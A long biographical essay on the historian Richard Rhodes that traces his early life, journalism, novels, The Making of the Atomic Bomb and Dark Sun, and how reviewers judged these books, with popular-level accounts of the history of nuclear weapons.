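# Richard Rhodes: the career of a nuclear historian and how AI researchers came to cite him

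## Who is Richard Rhodes, and how did he become a writer?

Richard Rhodes, born in 1937, is an American journalist, novelist and historian, best known for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The book is about 900 pages long and won the Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction, the National Book Award and the National Book Critics Circle Award. Three more volumes continued the history of nuclear weapons to about 2010. The Authors Guild credits Rhodes with twenty-seven books, most of them on other subjects. People read *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for its story of how physicists discovered that an atomic bomb was possible and then built one, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now cite it as a precedent for their own work.

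A few terms recur in Rhodes's nuclear books. Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, which releases a large amount of energy. In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. The Manhattan Project was the secret United States programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, a New Mexico laboratory led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The later hydrogen bomb is far more powerful and uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei.

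Rhodes came to nuclear history as an outsider. "I am a writer. I am not a physicist," he told Brian Lamb in a 1989 C-SPAN interview about *Farm*, his book on a Missouri farm family, which followed his book on the atomic bomb. It puzzled him that people kept asking why he had changed subject so sharply, because he had made his living for twenty years writing for magazines on whatever came up and had published four novels.

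### The farm school and Yale

Rhodes was born in Kansas City, Kansas, and was a year old when his mother killed herself. His father, a railway mechanic, raised two sons in boarding houses, then married a woman who starved and beat the boys. In 1949 Rhodes's older brother, Stanley, who was thirteen, went to the police. The court sent both brothers to the Andrew Drumm Institute, a private boys' home on a 360-acre working farm near Independence, Missouri, where Rhodes spent the next six years. He later told the story in a memoir, *A Hole in the World*.

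Rhodes traces his subject to those years. In *You will always have work, and it will be the best kind* (2012), a talk to a conference of literary journalists, he said that nearly all the scientists he had written about had their lifelong preoccupations in place by the age of twelve or sixteen. His own was human violence: where it comes from, what anyone can do about it and how people survive it. His early work fits this explanation, though such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight. His first successful essay was about the killing of coyotes, and his first novel was about snowbound emigrants who ate their dead.

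The farm school taught him to raise chickens, weld and butcher animals. He also learned public speaking there, through the local chapter of the Future Farmers of America, and told Lamb it was one of the skills that eventually led him to books. In Listening to America's *A Conversation with Richard Rhodes* (2024), he said he probably learned to write when he fell in love at church camp with a girl who lived 75 miles away and wrote her some 400 letters in a year.

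A Kansas City fund that sent local boys to Yale paid all of Rhodes's expenses there for four years. He believes he was the only applicant who ever literally met its terms, since he had no money for college. He planned at the time to become a Methodist minister, which had seemed to him the only occupation that would let him explore philosophical questions. At Yale he found that literature let him explore them too, and he dropped the plan. He worked on the college newspaper and graduated with honours in 1959.

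In his keynote address at the JFK Library's *PEN Hemingway Awards Ceremony 2009* (2009), Rhodes recalled a class from fifty years earlier. Lewis P. Curtis, a professor of history, had asked his students to find documents proving that the English beheaded Charles I. After much searching in the parliamentary record for 1649, Rhodes found a resolution to spend some shillings on black paint for the scaffold, and he thought he had his proof. Curtis listened to everyone's discoveries and then explained why none of them proved the beheading. An order for paint, a conviction for treason, a death sentence or even an eyewitness report might be mistaken or fraudulent. A historian can only sift limited evidence for what is probable and plausible, by standards on which responsible colleagues can agree. Rhodes said he had followed the argument well enough at twenty and understood it better once he had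 written history himself.

### Hallmark and the coyote hunt

According to the reference entry *Rhodes, Richard 1937–*, Rhodes was a writer trainee at *Newsweek* in New York in 1959, a staff assistant at Radio Free Europe in 1960, and an English instructor at Westminster College in Fulton, Missouri, in 1960–61. He then worked as book editing manager for Hallmark Cards, the greeting-card company in Kansas City, from 1962 to 1970.

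That title sounds grander than the job he remembers. He has described himself as a public relations man there, and recalls helping to develop a line of small gift books, all exactly 64 pages long, "which made for some interesting editing". A poet friend told him he would do better to drive a taxi. Rhodes disagreed, and the Hallmark job gave him a boss, Conrad Knickerbocker, who was already publishing fiction and book reviews. In *The Knickerbocker Rule*, Rhodes recalls that he timidly asked him how to become a writer, and that Knickerbocker told him to "apply ass to chair".

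Rhodes told Lamb that people find it hard to start writing because they fear they have no right to speak and that nobody should care what they have to say. He had gone through this himself, and thought he was 32 before he wrote anything worth signing. He discussed the problem at length in his own manual, *How to Write* (1995). A brief review in Publishers Weekly praised the book's encouragement for fighting psychological barriers but found its advice to novelists sketchy.

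An editor, Dick Kluger, asked Rhodes for a literary study of the American Midwest. According to the *Dictionary of Literary Biography*, as quoted in the reference entry, Rhodes froze in fear, convinced that he had no right to speak, and then produced two chapters that were "flat, uninspired, and pedestrian". A friend invited him to a coyote hunt in Kansas, where he watched both the slaughter and the people looking on without much feeling. He went home, got very drunk, reread Ernest Hemingway's nonfiction book about bullfighting, *Death in the Afternoon*, and began to write. *Esquire* published the resulting piece, which ended his writer's block, as "Death All Day in Kansas".

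The story is tidy, and most of it can only have come from Rhodes, but the date and the fear match what he told Lamb. Kluger had asked for a study of a whole region, which is hard to see all at once. The hunt gave Rhodes a single event to report, with killing in it and a crowd to observe, and Hemingway's *Death in the Afternoon* was a model for that kind of reporting. In it, Hemingway stands close to the deaths of animals, explains how the business works and treats the spectators' conduct as part of the subject. The title of Rhodes's essay closely echoes Hemingway's. Rhodes still admired the book in 2009, when he called it "beyond extraordinary" in the keynote and compared it to Picasso's pictures of bullfights.

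The essay became the cornerstone of his first book, *The Inland Ground: An Evocation of the American Middle West* (1970), which covered coyote hunting, hog butchering, wheat growing, the Mayo Clinic and the Writers' Workshop in Iowa. Publishers Weekly, in its notice of the 1991 revised edition, repeated its verdict on the original that the chapters "above all celebrate" the spirit and virtues of the prairies. The *Dictionary of Literary Biography* also found that the book celebrated the people's decency and ingenuity, but it saw "an egregious darkness in the heart" as well, made up of mindless slaughter, indifference and waste. The second reading seems more accurate, given the essay the book grew out of.

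According to the publisher's description at the bookseller Standaard Boekhandel, the *New York Times Book Review* named *The Inland Ground* one of the best books of its year, but few people bought it. The praise helps promote the book, but a publisher has no reason to invent poor sales. According to the same description, Rhodes still maintained two decades later, after winning a Pulitzer, that the book contained some of his best writing.

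### Ten articles a year

Rhodes left Hallmark in the year the book appeared. He was a contributing editor at *Harper's* from 1970 to 1974 and at *Playboy*, which then published serious journalism, from 1974 to 1980. To support a wife and two children, he had to write roughly ten magazine pieces a year. He learned that an editor who proposes an idea has already accepted it, so he said yes to everything, including soybeans, the bandleader Lawrence Welk, and a psychic dog in central Missouri. He would claim to know something about the subject, ask for a month, and then research it.

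Magazine work was a scramble, but it gave Rhodes practice in entering a field ignorant and learning enough to explain it to strangers. He has said there is nothing more fun. His second collection, *Looking for America* (1979), gathered magazine pieces from these years, including a profile of Oppenheimer. He supplemented his fees with fellowships from the Guggenheim Foundation in 1974–75 and the National Endowment for the Arts in 1978–79.

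### Four novels

Rhodes published fiction alongside his journalism. *The Ungodly* (1973) retells the ordeal of the Donner Party, the emigrants who took an untried short cut to California in 1846, many of whom died. Rhodes wrote the novel as a trail diary in five sections, running from "The Trail" to "Afterwards", with dates instead of chapters. Kirkus Reviews (1973) judged it "strong and stirring and fateful" but wondered whether it contained more gore than it needed. A much later blog review, The Little Professor's *The Ungodly*, was wary at first because good narrative historians do not necessarily make good novelists, but found the book's grotesque reworking of the clichés of pioneer spirit absorbing. Rhodes had in fact not yet written a full-length history, and the novel was his first attempt to tell a documented catastrophe, day by day, to readers who already knew how it ended. Stanford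 University Press reissued it in 2007, after his other three novels had gone out of print.

*Holy Secrets* followed in 1978, and then *The Last Safari* (1980), which began as a failed assignment. *Playboy* had sent Rhodes to Kenya to write about the Leakeys, the family of fossil hunters. Richard Leakey refused to give him any time and gave the magazine as his reason, though Rhodes suspected a prior arrangement with *National Geographic*. Rhodes hired a Land Rover and a driver, spent his two weeks on the tourist circuit, and realized when he got home that he had part of a novel.

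The reference entry classes *The Last Safari* as a murder mystery, but the chapter Rhodes read aloud in 2009 is a tall story in which a retired white hunter describes the day a drunken Hemingway fought a rhinoceros with half a plaid blanket. The comedy is broad, but Rhodes describes the charge carefully. Time slows, and the narrator notices a notch in the animal's ear with sky showing through it, the ticks on the folds of its neck and the salt lines spreading on Hemingway's shirt. The novelist Thomas Williams, a friend of Rhodes's, thought the Hemingway style was over the top. Rhodes partly agreed, but said it had helped him: "I learned to write action scenes."

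*Sons of Earth* (1981) is a thriller about fame. Its hero, Red Wainwright, is an astronaut who once brought a crippled spacecraft home from the moon. Celebrity wrecked his marriage and made him an alcoholic. He has recovered and grown rich from solar energy when a kidnapper takes his teenage son, giving him a few hours to find half a million dollars in gold. David Quammen, in the *New York Times Book Review*, thought the book succeeded "respectably" as a cliffhanger but had higher praise for its villain, another study of how someone becomes violent. The character, a fame-starved misfit, reminded Quammen of the men who had just shot John Lennon and Ronald Reagan.

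Each of Rhodes's novels sold worse than the last, but he calls them "good training" for writing factual narrative. He told Listening to America that factual narrative also has characters, a plot and a structure, and that its author must decide where to cut into the story and which incidents will dramatise it. He dislikes the word "nonfiction", which he traced to an 1867 report of the Boston Public Library, because it defines a whole literature by what it is not. He prefers "verity", from the Latin for truth. He thinks writing verity takes the same technical work as writing a novel, except that its facts must match sources a reader can check, while a novel need only be consistent with itself.

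In the 2012 talk, Rhodes himself raised the obvious objection from academic historians, that narrative brings the methods of fiction into history by filling the gaps between documents with structure, opinion and even speculation. He thinks the gaps are unavoidable and that filling them makes history a conversation with the reader. This defense depends on the writer's restraint. In 2009 he gave the example of his biography of the bird painter John James Audubon, who spent three years in Britain while his wife stayed in Louisiana. The surviving letters do not settle whether Audubon had lovers. Rhodes concluded that one attachment, in Liverpool, never became an affair, and called this "an informed guess, at best". A novelist could have decided the matter either way, and Curtis would presumably have accepted Rhodes's guess as long as it was labeled as a guess.

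By 1981, when he was 44, Rhodes had published two collections of journalism and four novels, but no full-length work of nonfiction. He had planned to write another novel, set at Los Alamos, before concluding that the true story did not need to be fictionalized.

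## How was The Making of the Atomic Bomb written, and what does it argue?

### From a rejected novel to a history

Rhodes's interest in the atomic bomb began with his magazine profile of Oppenheimer. According to *Rhodes, Richard 1937–*, he received a grant in 1976 to research the Los Alamos novel. The year and source of the grant are uncertain, because the entry does not name the funder and the date matches neither his Guggenheim fellowship nor his National Endowment for the Arts fellowship.

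Rhodes has told a less flattering version of how he gave up the fiction. He recalled in the Lawrence Journal-World's *KC native reflects on his classic book about Oppenheimer, time in Lawrence* that he had worked on a novel called "Fissions", about a Los Alamos scientist, and failed to get it published. He realized only then that "the way to tell this story is nonfiction". The novel's manuscript, which supports this version, survives among his papers at the state university in Lawrence, Kansas.

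Michael Korda, an editor at Simon & Schuster, gave Rhodes a $75,000 advance for the book. Korda had already invested in another book, *Day One*, and Rhodes believes Korda bought his proposal to protect that investment. The contract must date from about 1980, because Rhodes spent five years on the book and then waited about six months while Korda kept the finished manuscript on a shelf. Rhodes told Listening to America that the advance came in the early 1970s, which cannot be right.

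Rhodes's advance ran out long before he finished the book. The Ford Foundation helped pay for it with fellowships in 1981–83 and 1985, which span much of the time he was writing. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports books on science and technology, first gave him a fellowship in 1985. He remembers finding Sloan during the six-month wait for publication, when he was out of money and the foundation needed a writer for a different project. Sloan's money therefore mainly supported him until the book came out.

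### Learning the physics

According to HistoryNet, Rhodes's only formal scientific education was a course at Yale called "Physics for Poets". He taught himself the rest at the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, by reading the journals in which physicists had first reported their discoveries. The early papers in nuclear physics were very clearly written, which helped him as a beginner.

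Rhodes kept his notes on Indecks cards, a system that predates the personal computer. Each card had numbered holes around its edges. Rhodes assigned a number to each subject and punched that hole open on every card that dealt with it. To find those cards, he pushed a rod through that hole in the stack and shook it, and the punched cards fell out. He joked to the Lawrence Journal-World that this may have worked for graduate students, but not for a book of more than 800 pages. The cards and the manuscript, originally titled "Ultimate Powers", now fill ten large boxes.

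Rhodes also had to travel, because he could then see a document only at the library that kept it. He worked in archives in Washington. In Berlin he held the letter in which two German chemists described the strange result that proved to be nuclear fission. He also visited the Swedish village where the physicist who received the letter worked out what the result meant.

Many of the Manhattan Project's leading figures were still alive, mostly in their seventies and eighties, and twenty-one participants gave Rhodes interviews or answered his letters. They included Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate, and Luis Alvarez, who designed the detonation system for the first bombs. Edward Teller, who had resented Oppenheimer since Oppenheimer refused to let him pursue the hydrogen bomb during the war, allowed Rhodes three questions and eventually threw him out of the house. Rhodes used one question to ask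 what kind of laboratory director Oppenheimer had been. He expected abuse, but Teller said Oppenheimer was the best he had ever known.

Rhodes relied on documents rather than interviews for facts, because the scientists had told their stories so often that "the edges were all worn off" and the facts were jumbled. He treasured an endorsement from one participant who said the book had taught him things about the work he had been doing.

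### From Szilard's idea to Hiroshima

The narrative runs from the moment Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of an atomic bomb to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Almost half the book covers research before the bomb project, from the Curies to the discovery of fission, according to *More Than a History of the Bomb*, a review by Higinbotham, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos.

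In 1932 Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which airmen throw atomic bombs from a biplane. The next year, in London, he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading British physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atomic nucleus as moonshine. Szilard thought of the neutron, a newly discovered particle that has no electric charge and so is not repelled by a nucleus. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, they could break up two more atoms, then four, then eight. Rhodes said in Joseph Walker's podcast interview *Richard Rhodes* that eighty such generations give you the Hiroshima bomb. Eighty doublings come to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

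Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, and he began with light ones such as hydrogen and lithium. Rhodes thinks Szilard would have succeeded right away with uranium. Szilard later saw that such early success would have been a tragedy, because Hitler took power in 1933 and the West had not yet understood the danger.

The discovery came by accident in Berlin in December 1938. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded a uranium solution with neutrons, hoping to make elements heavier than uranium, and found much lighter ones from around the middle of the periodic table. They wrote to their former colleague Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had escaped to Sweden. Meitner and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out why on a walk in the snow by recalling the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's picture of the nucleus as a drop of liquid.

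Rhodes compares a uranium nucleus to a balloon full of water. Its 92 protons repel one another, and the force that binds the nucleus can barely hold them together. When a neutron enters, the nucleus wobbles until it stretches into a dumbbell shape, and the two ends push each other apart to form two smaller nuclei. Some of the original mass turns into energy, as given by Einstein's formula E = mc².

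Newspapers all over the world reported the discovery, and Alvarez read about it while having his hair cut in Berkeley. Rhodes said in *Richard Rhodes*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that Alvarez ran to his laboratory with the haircut half finished, took some equipment off the shelf and reproduced the reaction. One of Oppenheimer's students remembered that within a week there was a rather bad drawing of a bomb on Oppenheimer's blackboard.

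Many of the physicists who then pressed for a bomb were Jewish refugees who knew Nazi rule first-hand and knew that good physicists remained in Germany. In 1939 Szilard and other Hungarian émigrés used Albert Einstein's name to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. Rhodes argues that Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street financier, actually convinced the president. Many of the first reviewers focused on this claim, according to NYU Journalism.

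In Britain in 1940, Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb used about 125 pounds, but their estimate persuaded people that a bomb was feasible. The two men reckoned that a factory to separate the material would cost no more than a battleship. They could imagine no structure that would protect people from such a weapon, and the only defence they saw was deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with a bomb of one's own.

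The Germans were nowhere near building a bomb, though the fear that they might build one was reasonable. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes' Interview*, recorded in 2013, Rhodes explained that German physicists had tested graphite for slowing neutrons in a reactor without realizing how pure it had to be. Impurities absorbed the neutrons, so the Germans gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce. At the end of the war, American investigators found a half-sized reactor in a cave, still unable to sustain a chain reaction.

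The American programme, run by General Leslie Groves, employed about 600,000 people and cost two billion dollars. Rhodes insists that Groves, more than Oppenheimer, made it work, because Los Alamos could not have built a bomb without the uranium and plutonium from his factories. Oppenheimer's hardest moment came in the summer of 1944, when his scientists learned that a gun-type plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of plutonium into another, would melt before it could explode properly. He almost resigned, then reorganized the laboratory around a new design that squeezed a ball of plutonium with explosives. They tested it in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test. Three weeks later the United States dropped a uranium bomb of the simpler gun type on Hiroshima, and on August 9 it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

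By then Germany had surrendered, and many of the scientists had lost their original reason for joining the project. Walker asked Rhodes about Joseph Rotblat, the one physicist who left over this. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat suggested that most of his colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, others to save American lives, and others for fear of hurting their careers. Rhodes called this "rather cruel". The senior people he had interviewed all told him that they wanted to end the war, and one, whose brother had died in the Battle of the Bulge, believed that faster work might have saved him. Such a memory is hard to dismiss, but Rhodes did not trust these same elderly witnesses' well-worn stories for facts, and over forty years people can improve their account of their motives at least as easily.

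In *On Dropping Bombs*, a reflection for the seventieth anniversary of the bombings, Rhodes said that in the book he "was writing history, not opinion", though he has offered opinions since. He told the museum that the real moral decision came in 1943, when the Allies turned from trying to hit factories to burning whole cities, and that the military in 1945 saw the atomic bombs as a continuation of that bombing. He also accepts later research in Soviet, Japanese and American records that found that the Soviet Union's entry into the war, more than the bombs, decided the Japanese surrender.

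### Bohr's two-sided bomb

The book's main argument comes from Bohr, who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon afterwards visited Los Alamos. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled that physics had once seemed almost a spiritual quest, and that he and his colleagues were now working in its darkest corner. Bohr gave them hope. In quantum physics he had used the word "complementarity" for descriptions that exclude each other but are both necessary, such as wave and particle. He saw the bomb in the same way, as a mortal danger and also, because of that danger, a possible end to large-scale war. No country could expect to gain from attacking a nuclear power if it risked destruction in return. Oppenheimer used the same hope to recruit physicists, telling them that he could not describe the work, but that it would end this war and might end all war.

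Bohr did not expect the good side to come about by itself. The Soviet Union was an ally, and if the Americans and British surprised it with the bomb, its leaders would conclude that the weapon was meant for them as well. He therefore wanted talks with them before anyone used it and before an arms race began. Bohr saw science as an open world, in which researchers publish their discoveries and others build on them, and he wanted governments to bring some of that openness to the bomb.

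In 1944 Bohr put the idea to Roosevelt and to the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, but persuaded neither. Churchill in particular saw no reason for it. Britain was nearly bankrupt, and he wanted to preserve its special relationship with the United States. Oppenheimer later explained Bohr's position badly to a committee of American policy-makers. Just before this episode, Rhodes writes that "no one should presume to judge these men" as they faced a future that even Bohr could barely imagine. Reardon, in *Book review the making of the atomic bomb by Richard Rhodes*, considers this the most important sentence in the book.

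No one can know whether Bohr's plan would have worked, because no one tried it. Soviet physicists had already guessed that an American bomb project existed, because the leading American nuclear physicists had suddenly stopped publishing. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, whose story Rhodes later told in *Dark Sun*, supplied the secrets. An official announcement would therefore have given Moscow little new information, and Bohr's case depends on whether candour would have earned some trust.

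Rhodes uses death counts to support the other half of his argument, that the bomb ended world-scale war. He told Walker that war and the Holocaust killed 15 million people in 1943, and that war deaths fell to one or two million a year after 1945 and have stayed there. He sees no better explanation than nuclear deterrence, though he admits that it carries a permanent risk of a war that would destroy the human world. But by his own account the decline began before the first bomb exploded, so the bomb could at most explain why deaths stayed low. James Doyle (2015), who spent nearly 17 years at Los Alamos National Laboratory, rejects Rhodes's claim that the Manhattan Project changed the world for the better, and thinks it rests on a "biased and unsupported interpretation" of atomic history.

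### Was the bomb inevitable?

Patel asked whether anyone would have built the bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes said he had wondered about this for years and had come to think the bomb was "essentially inevitable, though perhaps not such an accelerated program".

Rhodes starts his argument with the discovery of fission. By 1938 laboratories in several countries were doing nearly the same experiments, so if Hahn and Strassmann had missed fission, someone in Berkeley, Paris or Cambridge would have found it. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told Rhodes that he spent three days in a deep gloom because he had overlooked it. Nobody had a reason to keep the result secret in peacetime, and once it was public, any competent nuclear physicist could see that a reactor and a bomb might be possible. Research started in France, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan. Each government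 then had to worry that whoever got the bomb first could dominate the rest.

Rhodes rejects the suggestion that the scientists should have agreed to forget the whole thing. He told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that scientists advance by reading one another's results, and that science would stop if they had to hide every discovery until someone had approved its moral consequences.

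The argument makes a strong case that the discovery of fission was inevitable, but a weaker one that the bomb was. Germany and Japan had capable physicists and wanted to win the war, but neither built a bomb. The Japanese calculated that enriching uranium would take about a third of their national electricity supply, and they never got beyond laboratory research. The physicist Julian Schwinger chose to work on radar because he doubted that a bomb would be ready before the war ended. The Americans succeeded because their government feared Hitler enough to spend two billion dollars on something that might not work. Without that fear, a bomb might have taken another decade or two, and political conditions would have been different by then. Rhodes concedes the delay but does not say how long it might have been or what governments might have done with the time.

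The book's proportions may make the bomb look more like a product of physics than it was. In a 1990 review for the *American Historical Review*, the historian Barton Hacker complained that the book lacked sustained attention to institutions. Grants and Nobel Prizes appear just when a scientist needs them. Experiments get many more pages than the production plants, although the project rivalled the prewar American car industry in size.

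### Prizes and reviews

Reference works disagree about the dates of the book and its prizes, mainly because it is dated 1986 but reached most readers in 1987. Publishers Weekly's *Making Atomic Bomb*, a trade review dated February 1, 1987, lists it as a February title. It won the National Book Award in 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *National Book Awards Told* reported. The National Book Critics Circle lists it as the general nonfiction winner for 1987; sources that give 1988 probably use the year of the announcement. The Pulitzer Prizes lists it as the general nonfiction winner for 1988.

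Rabi called the book "an epic worthy of Milton". He appears in it and had given Rhodes an interview, so he was not a neutral judge, but he knew the events as well as anyone. William Broad, in the *New York Times Book Review*, admired Rhodes for writing without preconceptions or moralizing and found the book "short on heroes and villains". Priscilla Johnson McMillan, in the *Chicago Tribune*, praised its clarity and its sound judgments about the science and the people.

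John Gross of the *New York Times* was less impressed, finding many of the portraits of scientists superficial and some of the phrasing awkward, though he thought the account of Trinity so tense that the outcome still seemed in doubt. He also saw "a tendency to look for scientific solutions to what are essentially political problems". Newman, writing in the journal *Poroi* about the decision to use the bomb, drew a similar conclusion about the scientists themselves, that scientific competence does not improve political wisdom, and gave Szilard as a leading example. This criticism applies only partly to Bohr. His proposal to consult an ally before surprising it was ordinary diplomacy, and he was right to expect an arms race, but his hope that wartime governments would behave like a community of physicists was less well founded.

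Academic historians mostly liked the book, but they disagreed about its scholarship. Zuoyue Wang (1989), in *Technology and Culture*, judged it "exceptionally well-written" and up to date, and noted that most of its material was already in print. Lawrence Badash, in *Nature*, thought the book accurate but called some of its biographical detail "psycho-babble". In 1990 Barton Bernstein, a historian of the atomic bombings, admired its drama but thought that Rhodes sometimes sacrificed the important to the vivid, used sources uncritically and perhaps did too little work in the archives. Robert Seidel, surveying books on the bomb that year for the history of science journal *Isis*, held that Rhodes did use reliable sources critically, and that one could ask little more of a professional history. Both opinions are defensible, because Rhodes took great care over facts but was writing a story, which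 left more room for people like Szilard than for administrative work such as procurement.

The book was not an instant bestseller and spent only a short time on the *New York Times* list, but it has since sold more than a million copies and appeared in twelve languages. "It changed everything," Rhodes told the Lawrence newspaper, explaining that he could now make a living writing books.

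## What did he write afterwards, and how was it judged?

Rhodes's only science course had been "Physics for Poets", but after the Pulitzer he held positions at several universities. According to *Rhodes, Richard 1937–*, he was a visiting fellow in the Defense and Arms Control Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988–89 and a visiting scholar in Harvard's history of science department in 1989–90. He has been an affiliate of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation since 2004. The MacArthur Foundation also funded him in 1990–91. The entry calls this a fellowship but lists it under the foundation's Program on Peace and International Cooperation, so it was a programme grant, not the MacArthur Fellowship known as the "genius grant".

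### Dark Sun and the Soviet bomb

About the first half of Rhodes's 731-page sequel, *Dark Sun: The Making of the Hydrogen Bomb* (1995), tells how the Soviet Union got an atomic bomb, and the hydrogen bomb becomes the main subject after that. Rhodes could not have written the first half in the 1980s, because it depends on documents that Moscow released after the Cold War. He also used files from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

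Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996). He noted that much of the new material came from the KGB, the Soviet security service, which wanted to prove its historical importance. The KGB therefore had reason to release mainly material that made its spies look decisive.

The haul was large, though. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's long summary with extracts, gives two figures that Rhodes found for its size. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentioned a new batch of about 3,000 pages. A physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Soviet physicists told a story that Kurchatov would compare a theorist's new formula with something in his safe, say it was wrong and send the theorist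 away to try again.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos. In a passage from *Dark Sun* quoted on Goodreads, Rhodes writes that Fuchs had been informing Soviet agents since 1941 and in June 1945 gave the courier Harry Gold a complete description of the plutonium bomb. General Groves had expected the Russians to need twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a copy of the bomb in August 1949.

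Rhodes told Patel that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, insisted on the American design because he knew it worked and did not trust his own scientists. The scientists designed their second bomb themselves, and it had twice the yield of the first at half the weight. This suggests that espionage saved the Soviet physicists time and mistakes, but that they were already capable of designing a bomb. Rotblat thought much the same, though he pointed out that without the stolen plans they might have gone wrong as the Germans had.

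Some of the help was legal. Under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme for allies, the United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in goods and services, including whole factories with their engineering drawings. Rhodes also tells the story of George Racey Jordan, an American officer at a Montana airfield, who grew suspicious of black suitcases bound for Moscow, opened some and reported finding State Department papers and notes about uranium. Jordan later found uranium and heavy water on the Soviets' lists of what they had received. The amounts, including one kilogram of uranium metal and about a litre of heavy water, were far too small to run a reactor.

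### The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led some American scientists and officers to demand a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In October 1949 eight scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, met to consider it. They recommended more reactors, more plutonium and smaller bombs for battlefield use, but unanimously advised against the Super.

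Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought nobody should ever build it. They doubted it would work, believed existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack just as well, and hoped American restraint would set an example. Rabi and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, wrote separately that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer later added a strategic argument that the United States had more to lose in a world with such weapons because more of its population lived in large cities.

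The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, called renouncing the weapon "foolhardy altruism" and warned that the country's position would be intolerable if only an enemy had it. President Harry Truman agreed. On January 31, 1950, David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, came prepared to object at length, but Truman cut the discussion short, asking, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Rhodes collects testimony that the debate had hardly mattered. Truman told an aide that he had settled the question the previous autumn, with $300 million in the commission's budget.

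At that point nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to heat fusion fuel until it burned by itself, but the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that this would fail. In January 1951 Ulam thought of using the fission bomb to squeeze the fuel first, and Teller turned the idea into a design. Rhodes concludes that Teller, the supposed father of the hydrogen bomb, had delayed it for years by clinging to his first scheme. Herbert York, the first director of the rival laboratory that Teller promoted, still gave Teller 51 percent of the credit.

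The new design also changed Oppenheimer's mind. He called it "technically sweet" and said that you go ahead with something like that and argue later about what to do with it. Rhodes comments that Oppenheimer never explained why technical promise should decide political and moral questions. The criticism is fair, because none of the advisers' moral or strategic objections had depended on the design. The new design did, however, remove their doubt that the weapon could work.

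Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, tried in 1952 to have the first hydrogen bomb test postponed. He thought a treaty banning such tests would be self-policing, because each side would know at once if the other broke it. He also thought an American test would destroy the chance of such a treaty. The test went ahead that November.

In March 1954 the Americans exploded a more practical device, Castle Bravo. They expected about five megatons but got fifteen, roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had counted only on lithium-6. They had missed a reaction in lithium-7, in which one neutron enters the nucleus and knocks two out. The fireball grew to nearly four miles across, and white coral dust fell on a ship thirty miles away.

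### Bethe and McDougall disagree

Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, reviewed *Dark Sun* in *Science*. He praised its "thorough research" and said its only fault was that it had kept him from other work. Few people knew the science better, but Bethe also appeared in the book and was one of its sources. In the Nuclear Museum's transcript *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*, Rhodes questions him about Soviet spying and Bethe's own part in the hydrogen bomb. That part was awkward because, according to American Scientist, Bethe first opposed the weapon on moral grounds, went back to weapons work after the Korean War broke out, and later described himself as the bomb's "midwife".

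Writing in *Commentary*, the historian Walter McDougall admired much of the book but found little evidence for Rhodes's claim that some mutual deterrence already existed between the two countries in 1949. If true, that claim would make most of the later arms race pointless. He also thought Rhodes had cast American officers as the villains who caused the race, without doing enough research in military and diplomatic records.

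McDougall is more convincing in the first argument, at least about nuclear weapons. According to *Dark Sun* itself, the Soviet Union had five atomic bombs at the end of 1950 and the United States had 298. The Red Army is more likely to have restrained Washington in 1949. Rhodes told Patel that the Soviets had two million men on the ground in Europe, while the American stockpile in the late 1940s was partly a bluff.

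The second objection is harder to settle. *Dark Sun* includes much damaging evidence about the military. After Fuchs's exposure, one brigadier general ignored good intelligence and reckoned that the Soviet stockpile might already equal the American one. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, crews in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service with so many improvised fixes that one officer said he could have launched one alone. WorldCat's summary of the book describes the air force general Curtis LeMay goading President Kennedy that week to attack with everything he had. But Truman, a civilian, decided to build the hydrogen bomb, and by Rhodes's own account he did so partly because Congress would have fought him otherwise.

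An anonymous critic in Kirkus Reviews wrote that David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) had covered the Soviet programme "much more authoritatively and concisely" than *Dark Sun*, and that Rhodes seemed to want to show off what he had learned from the archives. The critic liked Rhodes's judgment on Oppenheimer and Teller and his eye for detail, including a hydrogen bomb patent that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed jointly in 1946. Rotblat welcomed the Soviet material but doubted that Teller's delay made any difference to the arms race, which Rhodes estimated had cost the United States four trillion dollars.

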